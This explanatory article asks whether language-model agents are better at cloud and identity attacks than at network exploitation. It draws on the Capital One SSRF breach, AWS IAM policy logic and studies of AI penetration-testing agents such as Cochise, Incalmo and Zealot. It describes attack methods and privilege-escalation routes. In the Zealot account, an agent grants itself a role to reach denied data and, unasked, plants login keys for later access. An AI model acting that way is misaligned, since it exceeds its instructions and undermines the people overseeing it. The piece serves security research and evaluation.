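# Why cloud and identity attacks may suit language-model agents better than network exploitation

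## Exploiting software and misusing accounts: two ways to break in

Some intruders gain access to machines or data by exploiting flaws in software. Others log in with a stolen or badly protected credential and use whatever the account permits. Many break-ins combine the two methods. Misused accounts matter especially in the cloud, where organisations rent computers and storage from a provider and run everything by sending requests to the provider's interface.

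Researchers now test whether language models can carry out intrusions by themselves. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as running a program or sending a web request, receives the result as text, and then acts again. Some security researchers think such agents are better suited to misusing cloud accounts than to exploiting software across a network. If they are right, tests that use networks of ordinary computers may underestimate how well AI can hack.

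### Breaking in through software

An office network or data centre consists of hosts, such as servers and workstations. Many hosts run services, which are programs that wait for other machines to connect, like a web server, file share or database. An outside intruder starts by scanning, or sending probes to many addresses to learn which machines answer and what they run, often down to the version number. The intruder can then look up that version's published flaws and send an exploit, an input designed to make the flawed service do something its programmers never intended, ideally run the intruder's own instructions.

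Success at this point usually gives the intruder only a foothold. A web server, for example, tends to run under an account that can read the server's own pages and little else. The intruder therefore tries to gain greater permissions, which is called privilege escalation, through another flaw or a careless setting on the same host. Administrator rights give access to passwords and keys left on the machine, and the machine may be able to connect to others that the outside scan could not reach. Using one compromised system or account to reach another is called lateral movement. The intruder then scans again from the new position and repeats the process until they find something worth taking. Strictly speaking, network exploitation is the part of this work that abuses flaws in software running on the hosts.

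The most technical form of software exploitation is memory corruption. Programs written in languages such as C manage their own memory. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name, then copies in whatever it receives without checking the length. A 200-character name spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. By choosing exactly what overwrites that address, an attacker can control what the program does next. The WannaCry worm spread between Windows machines in 2017 using EternalBlue, a memory-corruption exploit.

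Building one takes precision. The right bytes depend on the exact version of the program and on where things sit in memory, and modern operating systems shuffle that layout and stop instructions from running in areas meant for data. A near miss often just crashes the service, and from across a network a crash looks much like silence. (Running an exploit that someone else has written and tested is a far lighter job than writing one, a difference that the phrase "exploiting a vulnerability" tends to hide.)

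Many software flaws don't involve memory corruption. In a command injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into an instruction for the operating system, and part of the text runs as a command. A web application may fail to check that the person requesting an account page owns the account. In Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java logging library, the library treated certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch and load code from an address in that text. Attackers exploit flaws like these largely through readable text, sending a request, reading the reply or error message, and adjusting, which is close to how people use a cloud provider's interface. The argument that agents are especially suited to cloud attacks is therefore strongest when the alternative is exploiting memory corruption, and much weaker when the alternative is exploiting a web flaw.

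### Accounts, roles and credentials in the cloud

Cloud customers never touch the hardware. They start a machine or delete a database by sending an API call, a structured request in a documented format, and get a structured reply. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its systems into two layers. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* defines the control plane as the layer that handles calls to create, describe, change, delete and list resources, such as launching a virtual machine or making a new storage folder, which AWS calls a bucket. The data plane does a service's everyday work, which includes reading and writing the files in a bucket. The distinction matters less to an intruder than to an engineer, because one system of permissions governs both listing the buckets and reading what is in them.

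That system is identity and access management, or IAM. An identity is a user or program that can make calls. A policy is a set of rules about which actions an identity may take on which resources. For each call, the provider uses the credential to establish the identity, checks the policies that apply, and carries out or denies the call. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) describes IAM as the cloud's "central gatekeeper", filling the role that firewalls and network segmentation had in a company's own data centre. It lists five layers of policy that can affect what an AWS identity may do, including rules on the identity, rules on the resource and limits for a whole organisation.

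If a policy grants too much access, the provider still carries out the call, because the policy allows it. The software has worked correctly, and whoever wrote the policy made the mistake. A setting that works as designed but grants access its owner did not intend is called a misconfiguration.

People usually have long-lasting credentials, such as a password. Programs often use a role instead. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that a role has permissions but no password or keys of its own, and that it does not belong to any one person. Whoever assumes the role receives temporary credentials for the session, which last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*. Until they expire, they work almost exactly like permanent ones, and a thief who holds them generally has the role's permissions.

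The metadata service is an address inside a rented machine that gives programs on it information about their surroundings. If the owner has attached a role to the machine, programs can also get that role's current credentials there. AWS replaces these credentials automatically and makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. Developers therefore don't have to leave permanent keys in files. But an outsider who can get a program on the machine to fetch that address and pass back the response obtains a working credential.

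Identities can be kept outside the cloud account. Many companies have their staff sign in through an identity provider, an outside service that confirms who they are to the other services they use, and AWS gives people who sign in this way temporary access. Software-as-a-service, which means ready-made applications such as e-mail or a customer database that run on the vendor's machines, works similarly. After someone signs in, or connects one application to another, the service issues a token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request in place of a password. An attacker who steals the token can get the same access as one who steals the password.

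### The Capital One breach

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, copied the data of about 100 million credit card applicants from the AWS storage of Capital One, an American bank. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment, United States v. Paige A. Thompson* (2021) describes the steps of the theft, and a jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

Thompson began much as a network intruder would. She built scanners that searched the public-facing servers of AWS customers for one fault in their web application firewalls, programs that sit in front of a website and filter out hostile requests. A setting in Capital One's firewall let outside requests through to places they should never have reached, including the metadata service. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) identified the method as server-side request forgery (SSRF), a web flaw that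 makes a server fetch an address chosen by the attacker. Thompson could not contact the metadata service from her own computer, but the firewall could, and it relayed her request. The service returned the temporary credentials of the firewall's role.

Only that step abused software, and it corrupted no memory. Whether it exploited a software flaw at all is debatable. Amazon told Krebs on Security that the cause was a misconfigured firewall and not the underlying infrastructure. The metadata service handled this request as it would one from any program on the machine.

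IAM permitted every call Thompson made after that, regardless of whether it was legal. She used the role's credentials to request a list of Capital One's buckets from AWS (a control-plane call), then copied files from buckets the role could read to a server at her home (data-plane work, in AWS's terms). She did not need to escalate privileges. According to Krebs on Security, the firewall's role could list and read the files in any bucket, although a firewall has no obvious reason to read credit-card applications. The indictment charges that by sending the copy commands Thompson "implicitly represented" that they came from someone entitled to send them. The credentials were genuine, and AWS had no rule in place to distinguish her from the firewall. Capital One learned of the theft from an outsider's email about four months after the copying began.

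People blamed the customer or the provider depending on which step they thought should have been fixed. Stephen Schmidt, then the chief information security officer of AWS, pointed to the customer. In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, quoted in CyberScoop's *Amazon Web Services finds no ‘significant issues’ at other companies allegedly breached*, he cited the firewall's configuration and permissions "likely broader than intended". He added that SSRF was only one of several ways someone already through the firewall could have reached the data. Evan Johnson, who managed product security at the internet company Cloudflare, thought the provider could have done more, noting that Google's cloud already required extra identifying information in requests to its metadata service. Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren took a similar view. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, they urged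 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, to investigate whether Amazon's failure to secure its services against SSRF was an unfair business practice. Later in 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service, in keeping with its policy of adding layers that limit the damage when an application has a flaw.

Both sides had a point. A stricter metadata service would have made the credentials harder to steal, and a role with fewer permissions would have given the attacker little access even if they were stolen.

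The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* reports that Thompson downloaded data from more than 30 entities, including Capital One, and planted cryptocurrency-mining software on some of the servers she could reach. AWS, however, had said in August 2019 that it knew of no breaches at other "noteworthy" customers. Capital One paid an $80 million fine and settled customers' lawsuits for $190 million. Thompson put hundreds of hours into the scheme, even though it required no sophisticated exploit. But once she had a scanner for one common mistake, she could try it on many AWS customers.

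### Where the two kinds of attack mix

In a test, an AI agent followed the same order as the Capital One attack, exploiting a web flaw first and making cloud calls afterwards. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, built Zealot, a system in which one agent directs three specialist agents, and ran it in a deliberately weakened Google Cloud environment. Zealot scanned a neighbouring network, found a web application with an SSRF flaw, and took the access token of a service account, Google's equivalent of a role for programs, from the metadata service. When Google Cloud denied it access to a dataset, it exported the data to a new bucket and granted itself permission to read that bucket. The scan and the web exploit are standard network intrusion, and the remaining steps are IAM abuse. Because Zealot succeeded at both, this test alone cannot show which suits the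 agent better.

Identity attacks also happen on ordinary hosts. Many companies that run Windows keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users, computers and groups. An intruder with one workstation on such a network can sometimes gain much more access without a software exploit, by reusing credentials that other people's logins have left on the machine, or by finding that a minor account is allowed to reset an administrator's password. Like cloud attacks, these depend on permissions and group memberships. AWS also lets companies use Active Directory as a source of sign-ins, and when they do, one stolen office password can give access to both the Windows network and the cloud.

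It helps to keep apart what a step abuses and where it takes place.

| What the step abuses | On an office network | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | An overflow in a Windows file-sharing service | An overflow in a program on a rented machine |
| Another software flaw | Command injection in an internal website | SSRF that reaches the metadata service |
| Permissions that work as set | Resetting an administrator's password through an Active Directory right | Listing and copying stored files with a role's credentials |

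Exploiting an overflow on an office server is very different from making a permitted call to a cloud provider. Command injection and SSRF are more alike, as are the two kinds of permission abuse in the bottom row. Evidence that agents do well "in the cloud" or badly "on networks" is therefore of little use unless we know which of these tasks they faced.

### Cyber ranges and the two claims

Evaluators cannot lawfully test an agent on a stranger's systems, so they use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. A typical exercise gives the attacker a starting position and a goal, perhaps a file on a distant server, and the evaluators record how far the attacker gets. A host-centric range consists mainly of servers, workstations and network services, with little or no cloud control plane. It may well include Active Directory, so it can still involve identity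 attacks.

The debate concerns two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that language-model agents are better suited to cloud and identity attacks than to network exploitation, mainly because cloud and identity work consists of documented calls with readable replies. This claim is about the agents, so a fair comparison of their results on both kinds of task would do much to settle it.

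The other claim is that host-centric ranges therefore understate what agents can do. Showing that cloud attacks suit agents better isn't enough to establish this. The ranges would have to leave out the work that agents do best, and that work would have to open routes into real organisations that the range scores don't reflect. Agents could be better at cloud attacks and the ranges could still measure their overall ability accurately, for instance because the Active Directory portions exercised much the same skill. A range without a cloud could also understate an agent with no special talent for cloud work, because a real intruder would have had more ways in.

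## The case that cloud and identity attacks suit language-model agents

Language models and cloud providers' control planes both take in text and put out text. Providers publish manuals for nearly all control-plane calls on the open web, where AI developers gather much of their training data.

Unit 42 made the most direct case for a special fit, giving four reasons in its report on the Zealot test. First, every action in a cloud can be done through code, so an agent never has to find a button on a screen. Second, an intruder with a cloud credential can often query which machines, buckets and databases exist and what the credential permits, whereas an intruder on an office network has to probe a machine and infer from the replies what it is running. Third, a large company's cloud may contain thousands of roles and policies, written by different teams over many years, and an agent that checks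 them systematically may find a path that human reviewers missed. Finally, an intruder with valid credentials is harder to detect because they look like a legitimate user.

Unit 42 offers these reasons as background without testing them individually, and its parent company sells cloud security. The reasons also differ in how closely they relate to language models. For example, Capital One took about four months to learn that Paige Thompson, who had no AI agent, was misusing valid credentials.

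*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out a kind of complexity that arises when services pass permissions on to one another: routes to greater privileges can emerge that exist only in the system as a whole. But ordinary software is good at tracing routes through a map of permissions. BloodHound, which contains no language model, has long done so for Active Directory. A model can add some judgement about what the entries mean, such as guessing that a dataset labelled "production" is worth more to a thief than one labelled "test".

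A script can also call a cloud interface, but it can only handle replies its author foresaw. Any advantage agents have over scripts in the cloud probably comes from how they respond to unexpected replies, especially refusals.

### Replies an agent can act on

The best early evidence comes from identity attacks on Active Directory. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, gave an agent called Cochise a Linux machine inside Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network of Windows servers. GOAD's accounts belong to three domains, each with its own administrators. Cochise's planner, running OpenAI's o1 model, kept a structured to-do list and chose the next task. Its executor, running the cheaper GPT-4o, typed commands, read the output and tried again, for up to ten rounds per task.

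The agent began with a list of likely user names and no passwords. It took over at least one account in each of six two-hour runs and five different accounts across all the runs, at an average cost of $17.47 per account. It did this even though 35.9% of its commands were invalid.

The agent could often repair its failed commands. GPT-4o kept choosing the wrong option for one directory-search program, but that option happened to print the program's help page, from which the agent worked out the correct command. It also installed missing programs. But some security tools report a network error when the fault is a wrong password or a badly written user name. Happe and Cito found that these misleading messages blocked repairs because they gave the agent no indication of what to change. Its attempts to use one password-cracking program failed 94% of the time, because it supplied the data in the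 wrong format.

When a cloud provider refuses a request, the error message often names the refused action and the identity that made the request. An agent can then look for another identity that has the permission, or another permitted action that reaches the same data. The request format is also fairly consistent across a provider's services. Cochise, by contrast, used 72 different command-line programs, written by many people with different conventions.

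Some of those programs waited for a person to type something. Cochise could not answer, so they hung until a ten-minute limit ended them. Programs that listen to network traffic caused similar trouble because they print results as they arrive and are designed for someone to watch. An API call usually has a definite end. If a cloud operation takes a long time, the agent can check its progress with another call, without keeping a session open.

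The study also contains direct evidence that reading helps with identity attacks. The agent opened files on shared folders and found an account's password in a script. It also noticed that the user names came from *Game of Thrones* and made up passwords to match. A conventional vulnerability scanner does neither. But when the agent read a message between two characters that hinted at a password, it failed to connect the hint with their accounts.

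Training data also helped, up to a point. Happe and Cito saw no need to give OpenAI's models reference material on penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), because preliminary tests showed that the models had already learned enough about it. The researchers did have to add a few tips about particular programs. Cloud providers' manuals are long and detailed, so models should have learned their API calls well. But famous software flaws are also documented in detail, and models have memorized those too.

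### Fragile exploits and unstable sessions

An intruder who exploits software on a network also has to get the exploit to work and then keep control of the machine. Happe and Cito note that even EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry, often fails and can crash its target. An intruder with a valid credential can make API calls without an exploit, and those calls work whenever the access policy allows them.

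*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examines the logs of agents that failed to attack networks of many hosts. The best existing system just gave a model a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. Depending on the model and the network, 47–90% of the tasks that system attempted were irrelevant to a successful attack. It also got the commands wrong in 6–41% of tasks. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 tried to exploit the flaw in Apache Struts, a web application framework, that attackers had used against the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, but it produced a long request that did not work.

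When an exploit worked, the agent often reran it for each command it wanted to execute on the compromised machine. Human attackers usually run the exploit once, to install a program that then accepts their commands. Rerunning it is workable for one machine, but if the agent reaches a second machine through the first and a third through the second, each command to the third depends on the whole chain working again. The agent also tried ordinary remote logins, which firewalls often blocked.

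Output also accumulated in the agent's context, the text a model reads when choosing its next action. In one run the agent issued 108 commands and ended with almost 158,000 characters in its context. More than 30,000 of them came from a single command, which returned a list of file paths. Singer and colleagues think such long contexts make it hard for a model to keep track of its plan.

Incalmo, the proposed remedy, resembles a control plane for attacks. The model writes short Python programs that combine five kinds of task: scanning a network, searching a machine for information, moving to another machine, gaining greater permissions, and copying data out. Software that contains no language model then chooses and runs the right tools or exploits. One supporting service stores what the attack has discovered so that the model can query it, another works out possible routes, and a third maintains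 control of captured machines.

Singer and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 hosts, with five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each. They counted a network as a success if the agent obtained at least one critical file or machine in any attempt. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the command line. It obtained every critical file and machine in 9 of the 40. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

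These networks had known vulnerabilities and no defenders. Anthropic, the AI company that worked with Carnegie Mellon University on Incalmo, also said that the team had built some of the tooling with the scenarios in the first round of tests in mind. Still, the model was the same in both conditions, and changing the layer between it and the network made a very large difference. The cloud already has a structured interface, so it might give agents the same benefit without an added layer.

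One of the control experiments undermines that conclusion. Singer and colleagues replaced the five large tasks with 19 small predefined ones, such as reading a file or exploiting Apache Struts, but let the model keep its database and route-finder. This version failed on all ten networks they tried, with all ten models. So a tidy interface wasn't enough, and much of Incalmo's advantage came from software that built expert knowledge into a few large tasks. A cloud provider's calls are mostly small actions like the 19 tasks, and no provider offers a call that finds the route to the next account and takes it.

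### What newer models have changed

The studies above used models from 2024 and 2025, and later ones need much less help. Anthropic compared two of its models on the Equifax simulation, giving them a command line and standard tools but not Incalmo. Sonnet 3.5 searched the attacker's own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped before scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 identified the web application, recalled the Struts flaw and wrote a working exploit for it. It then reached the databases by sending every command through that exploit, a method that Singer and colleagues had criticised as brittle. It succeeded in two of five attempts. On five of nine simulated networks, it made no meaningful progress without Incalmo.

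Schneier (2026) drew attention to these results in January in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, and they already look dated. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described the exploit-writing ability of a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a step-change. The model could find complex vulnerabilities, turn them into the building blocks of an exploit, and combine those into complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed it carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to. As models get better at writing exploits, they gain less from attacks that don't require one.

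Identity attacks have also become easier. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) rebuilt their agent in 630 lines of code and returned to the GOAD network with newer models, averaging the results over five runs per model.

| Model | Accounts taken per hour | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 16 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 38 | $0.74 |

The earlier agent had averaged 1.8 accounts per two-hour run. Part of the jump occurred because an agent that gains control of a domain's main server can copy all the credentials stored there at once. But each new model also took over all three domains in three of its five runs. Happe and Cito concluded that targets of this difficulty leave little room to measure further progress.

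The software around the model may still matter for thoroughness. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) used a system of 22 specialist agents and 7 prepared attack sequences on the same practice network. With Claude Opus 4.8, the system took over all three domains in 134 minutes. Across nine models, it covered 96–100% of the attack techniques, while models working directly from a command line covered 21–54%. Dos Santos was testing a tool he had built, on a lab whose weaknesses are public. An attacker needs only one route, so a model that covers half the techniques may still take over the whole network.

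Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, found that the choice of surrounding software mattered less with a better model. Five systems completed between 27% and 39% of a set of web-security tasks with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. A convenient interface may also help less as models improve, since it too makes up for things that models used to do badly.

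### What retries are worth

Even a good agent fails at some steps, and an intrusion usually requires several successful steps in a row. If an attack has six steps and the agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%.

If the agent can try each step up to three times and the tries are independent, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. It completes each step with probability 0.936, and all six steps with probability 0.936⁶, or about 67%. In general, with a chance *p* of success per try, *k* tries per step and *n* steps, the probability of completing the attack is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)ⁿ.

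Repeated tries make a mediocre agent fairly dangerous, and this is a large part of the case that cloud attacks suit agents. A failed memory-corruption exploit may crash the service, and a few wrong passwords may lock the account, so the agent may not get another try. But a refused API call normally changes nothing except for adding a log entry, which can help defenders detect the attack.

The agent must also detect when a step has failed, because otherwise it won't retry it. Dos Santos reports that models working without his system made 3.2 times as many false claims of success.

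If the agent can read why its first try failed, its second can be better. Say the error message raises the chance of success from 60% on the first try to 80% on later ones. The agent then gets through each step 98.4% of the time and completes the attack about 91% of the time. Cochise made this kind of retry after accidentally bringing up a help page.

Often, though, one failed try makes another failure more likely, because the same model with the same information tends to make the same mistake. Suppose that at each step there is a 20% chance that the agent has a blind spot and will fail however often it tries, and that otherwise each try succeeds 75% of the time. The first try still works 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75), so a test that allowed one try per step would not reveal the blind spots. With three tries per step, the agent completes the attack only about 24% of the time, and unlimited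 tries would raise that to 26%.

| Assumption | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 60% | 5% |
| Three tries, half of first-try failures permanent | 79% | 24% |
| Three independent tries | 94% | 67% |
| Three tries, later ones improved by a readable error | 98% | 91% |

These numbers are invented, but there is good evidence that real failures repeat. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed attempts at penetration testing. In 42%, the agent lacked a tool or knowledge, or wrote a command incorrectly. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but planned poorly. For example, it forgot credentials it had found earlier or committed too soon to a poor line of attack. Better tools did not fix these planning failures, which made up 79% of the failures on GOAD, where an attack may take five to ten steps. On short web tasks, most failures were of the kind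 that better tools fix.

A clean cloud interface should mainly reduce failures caused by tools and syntax. Clear error messages from the provider will not help an agent that has forgotten which role it captured an hour ago.

Separate runs of one model also tend to resemble each other. Happe and Cito stopped after six runs in 2025 because two successive runs had turned up no new accounts or leads. They also saw one mistake repeat because the executor's memory was wiped after each task, so it repeatedly had to work out how to use a program correctly.

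Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Beyond Automation*, when they gave 20 penetration testers the same AI assistant and eight hours to attack a test network. The attack paths tended to converge, although a tester's intervention could send the assistant in a new direction. When the same model ran alone for eight hours, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal host. This was a single reference run with a small, inexpensive model, so it is weak evidence about the best agents. But it suggests that another eight hours might not have helped much, and that a different point of view could help more than another try.

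### Zealot in full

Zealot combines most of these mechanisms in a real but deliberately weakened Google Cloud environment. Unit 42 published the test on April 23, 2026, according to SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42*.

A supervisor agent recorded everything the attack had discovered, including services, captured machines, credentials and cloud resources, and chose which of three specialists would act next. The infrastructure agent scanned networks. The application security agent looked for flaws in websites and collected credentials. The cloud security agent used those credentials to examine permissions and access data. Each specialist saw only the supervisor's latest instruction, not the others' findings. Unit 42 limited what they saw to keep them from being distracted, and says that agents without a supervisor had duplicated or undone each other's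 work.

Like Incalmo, Zealot had one component that planned and others that carried out the plan, but Zealot's specialists were themselves language-model agents. Singer and colleagues had tried that with Sonnet 3.5 in every role, and it failed on all three networks they tested.

Unit 42 told Zealot in its prompt that it was on a rented machine in Google Cloud and that its mission was to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. Unit 42 gave no directions on how to do this. The attack then went through four phases.

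1. **Reconnaissance.** The infrastructure agent found a second private network connected to its own, and on it a machine running a web application.
2. **Initial access.** The application security agent found the application's SSRF flaw and used it to take the service account's token.
3. **Cloud enumeration.** The cloud security agent used the token to list the account's permissions and the available datasets. It chose one with "production" in its label, tried to read it, and got an "Access Denied" error.
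4. **Escalation and exfiltration.** The agent exported the table to a new bucket, found that the account could not read the bucket's contents either, granted itself a role that could, and took the data.

The workaround in the last phase best illustrates the argument from readable errors. A fixed script that expected to read the dataset would have stopped at the refusal. The agent met two obstacles in a row, identified each from the environment, and got past both with calls the account was allowed to make.

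This route required unusually generous permissions. The account could both export sensitive tables and grant roles on the new storage, and removing either ability would have stopped the attack by this route. Unit 42 likewise observes that breaking any one link in the attack chain stalls the whole operation.

In its tests, Zealot also changed course when it got stuck. Its first service account had few permissions, but the cloud security agent noticed the connection to the other network, and the supervisor sent the infrastructure agent back to scan it. Through the application there, Zealot obtained a second account with much broader permissions. On another occasion, it planted login keys on a compromised machine so that it could return later, although nobody had asked it to. This may be because securing continued access is a standard step in published accounts of intrusions, and a model trained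 on many of them will tend to include it. Unit 42 made the stronger claim that it was a sign of "emergent intelligence".

Unit 42 describes several occasions when an agent went into a loop and a person had to step in. Its example is the infrastructure agent, which often kept examining an address long after a human observer could see that it was irrelevant. Cochise behaved similarly in 2025, returning to a single task more than five times in a row at least once in every run. Unit 42's example comes from scanning a network rather than from the cloud calls, which may be a sign that the cloud part suited the agent better. But this is one anecdote, and Unit 42 doesn't report how many loops there were or where they occurred.

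It also does not name the models or give the number of runs or the share that succeeded. The test therefore shows that an agent can complete this sequence, but not how often it would. The planted weaknesses also limit the test, because they guarantee that a route exists. A real company's account may have none, and the agent has to decide when to give up. Heath Renfrow, the chief information security officer of the recovery firm Fenix24, told SC Media that Zealot had shown AI applying known techniques to "a pre-weakened environment", with a clear objective and sufficient tools, but not autonomous hacking in the wild.

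Unit 42 says that exposed metadata services, excessive roles and badly configured service accounts exist in most cloud environments today, and it recommends its company's products for finding them. The individual weaknesses are common enough to be worth an attacker's time, as Thompson's scanners showed. It is harder to say whether they often combine to form a complete path from a web application to a valuable dataset, and Zealot ran in an environment deliberately built to contain one.

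## The case that permissions and logging make the cloud harder for agents

Zealot got its data because a service account could grant itself a permission it lacked. A carefully run cloud account would not allow that, and several separate rules might block the same request. The provider also logs refused calls, so an agent that learns by trial and error leaves evidence of its failed attempts. These are serious reasons to think the cloud is harder for agents than its tidy interface makes it look.

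### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

By default, AWS denies any request that no policy allows, unless it comes from the root user, the identity with full access that comes with an account. AWS calls this an implicit deny. A policy can also contain an explicit deny, a rule that forbids an action and overrides every rule that allows it.

Two kinds of policy can grant permissions, and the others can only limit them:

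- An **identity policy** lists what a user, group or role may do.
- A **resource policy** belongs to a bucket or other resource and lists who may use it.
- An **organisation-wide policy** sets the maximum permissions for many accounts at once.
- A **permissions boundary** sets the maximum for one user or role.
- A **session policy** sets the maximum for one set of temporary credentials.

For a role acting within its own account, the order of evaluation published by AWS (2025) comes to roughly this:

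allowed = no explicit deny **and** organisation allows **and** (identity policy **or** resource policy allows) **and** boundary allows **and** session policy allows

A limit that nobody has set up does not block the request. Any rule can also include conditions, such as the network address a request must come from or a label the resource must have.

The formula has exceptions. If a bucket's policy grants access to a role, the role's permissions boundary still applies, but if it grants access directly to a user or to one particular session, the request can succeed even if the boundary doesn't allow the action. When the caller and the bucket belong to different accounts, both the caller's identity policy and the bucket's policy must allow the request.

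AWS's manuals don't always explain this. *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* states that "Resource-based policies are not limited by permissions boundaries", which is wrong when the policy grants access to a role. A model that learned the rule from that page would sometimes predict the wrong result. Some of the detail was not public until Dan Peebles, an engineer on one of AWS's permission-analysis tools, and a colleague presented it at a conference session that the Cloud Security Alliance wrote up.

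### A role that can do less than it appears to

Suppose an intruder steals the credentials of a role that a company's reporting program uses. The role's identity policy allows every action on every bucket. The company has also given the role a permissions boundary that limits it to reading, and an organisation-wide policy forbids anyone outside the company's network from reading payroll files. The intruder, working from outside, tries three things.

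| Layer | Read a sales report | Delete a sales report | Read a payroll file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Bucket's policy | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Permissions boundary | Allows | Does not allow | Allows |
| Organisation-wide policy | Allows | Allows | Explicitly denies |
| **Result** | **Allowed** | **Denied** | **Denied** |

An agent that read only the identity policy would expect all three requests to work. AWS warns that other policies can restrict even an identity with administrator access. A condition on the network address could also have distinguished Paige Thompson from the Capital One firewall whose credentials she was using.

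The error messages would help the agent less than the argument from readable replies suggests. AWS has named the type of policy behind a refusal since 2021, and on January 21, 2026, it announced that messages would identify the exact policy (AWS, 2026). Classmethod's *I Checked the Conditions Under Which the Policy ARN Is Displayed* (2026) dates the same change for Amazon's file storage to August 13. But the message gives only the policy's identifier. According to AWS's *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, callers still need permission to read the policy's contents, and they get the identifier only if they are in the same account or organisation as the policy.

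In the payroll case, the agent would learn which organisation-wide policy had blocked it, but not whether the problem was its network address or something else, such as a missing second login factor. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* advises customers to ask their administrator whether an organisation-wide policy is blocking a request, which a thief can't realistically do. When several types of policy block one request, the message names only one type, so an agent that gets past the first block may still be stopped by another.

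This argument is strongest for companies that use all the layers, but many don't. AWS describes permissions boundaries as "not common". At Capital One, a firewall's role could read any bucket.

### Searching a map with missing parts

An account's owner can read its policies and simulate requests against them. Classmethod's *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features* shows that AWS's simulator can now include organisation-wide policies too. An intruder can see only what the stolen credentials allow, and many identities cannot read even their own policies.

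Permission to read policies may also be split between users. In one case from Nguyen and colleagues, one user can list the names of the policies attached to a given user but cannot open them, while another can open any policy but needs its name, so neither can read the policies alone. Their tool, SkyEye, combines what several stolen credentials reveal. On 22 scenarios of their own design, it recovered an average of 99% of the available information, while the five older tools they compared each averaged about 15% or less. The scenarios favour a tool built to combine credentials, but they show how little one credential may reveal.

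If SkyEye cannot read or simulate the policies, it finds out what a credential permits by trying nearly 8,000 read-only actions. It leaves out actions that change something, because most of them need details that the tool would have to supply. But those are the actions that can give an intruder greater permissions.

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, went through more than 14,000 AWS operations to find every way one identity can acquire another's permissions, and sorted the methods into five categories. An identity can request more permissions for itself, get another service to grant them, join a group or take on a role that has them, run code under a more powerful identity, or create or reset that identity's credentials. The categories break down into 219 templates, each covering the operations that can pass permissions from one type of identity to another.

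Privilege escalation then becomes a search problem. The intruder starts with a set of permissions. Using one of them may give the intruder access to another identity, whose permissions are then added to the set. The account contains an escalation path if some sequence of these steps gives the intruder the permission they want.

*Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) gives an example of a five-step attack. A department's administrator role can create and change roles within its department but cannot change itself. A sensitive storage bucket's policy admits only roles from a different department. An intruder with the administrator role can create a new role, give it wide permissions over storage, switch to it, remove the bucket's policy, and read the files. Each policy looks sensible when read separately. Searching for such a route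 can be risky because successful steps change the account. Shevrin and Margalit point out that in AWS a step can even take away permissions the intruder had before.

Hu and Khurshid measured how much a partial view of an account's configuration hinders the search for escalation paths. They generated 2,500 configurations with a language model and checked by hand that each contained an escalation path. The configurations averaged 137 identities and 1,282 permissions, somewhat fewer than in two real configurations from a cloud security startup. In 500 test cases, they hid part of the configuration and let their software ask a simulated account owner whether a given identity had a given permission. There were about 8,400 possible questions, and the owner could decline to answer.

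The software missed 57% of the escalation paths when it asked 10 questions and still missed 27% when it asked 100. A version that picked its 100 questions at random missed more than 93%.

An intruder is usually in a worse position than the software. The software could query the account owner about any known identity, whereas an intruder can only make trial calls with credentials already in hand, and each wrong guess is a refused call. Some stolen roles can read the whole configuration, though, which largely removes the difficulty.

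### Software already does the searching

Conventional programs can trace these routes in the cloud, as BloodHound does on an office network, and an agent can run those programs. Shevrin and Margalit used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, up to a chosen number of steps. On a laptop, it took under 40 seconds to find routes of up to five steps in single accounts with hundreds of identities and resources. Searching 80 accounts together for a two-step route took about six and a half minutes. Hu and Khurshid's software for fully visible accounts found every route in their tests and took at most 40 seconds on the larger of the two real configurations.

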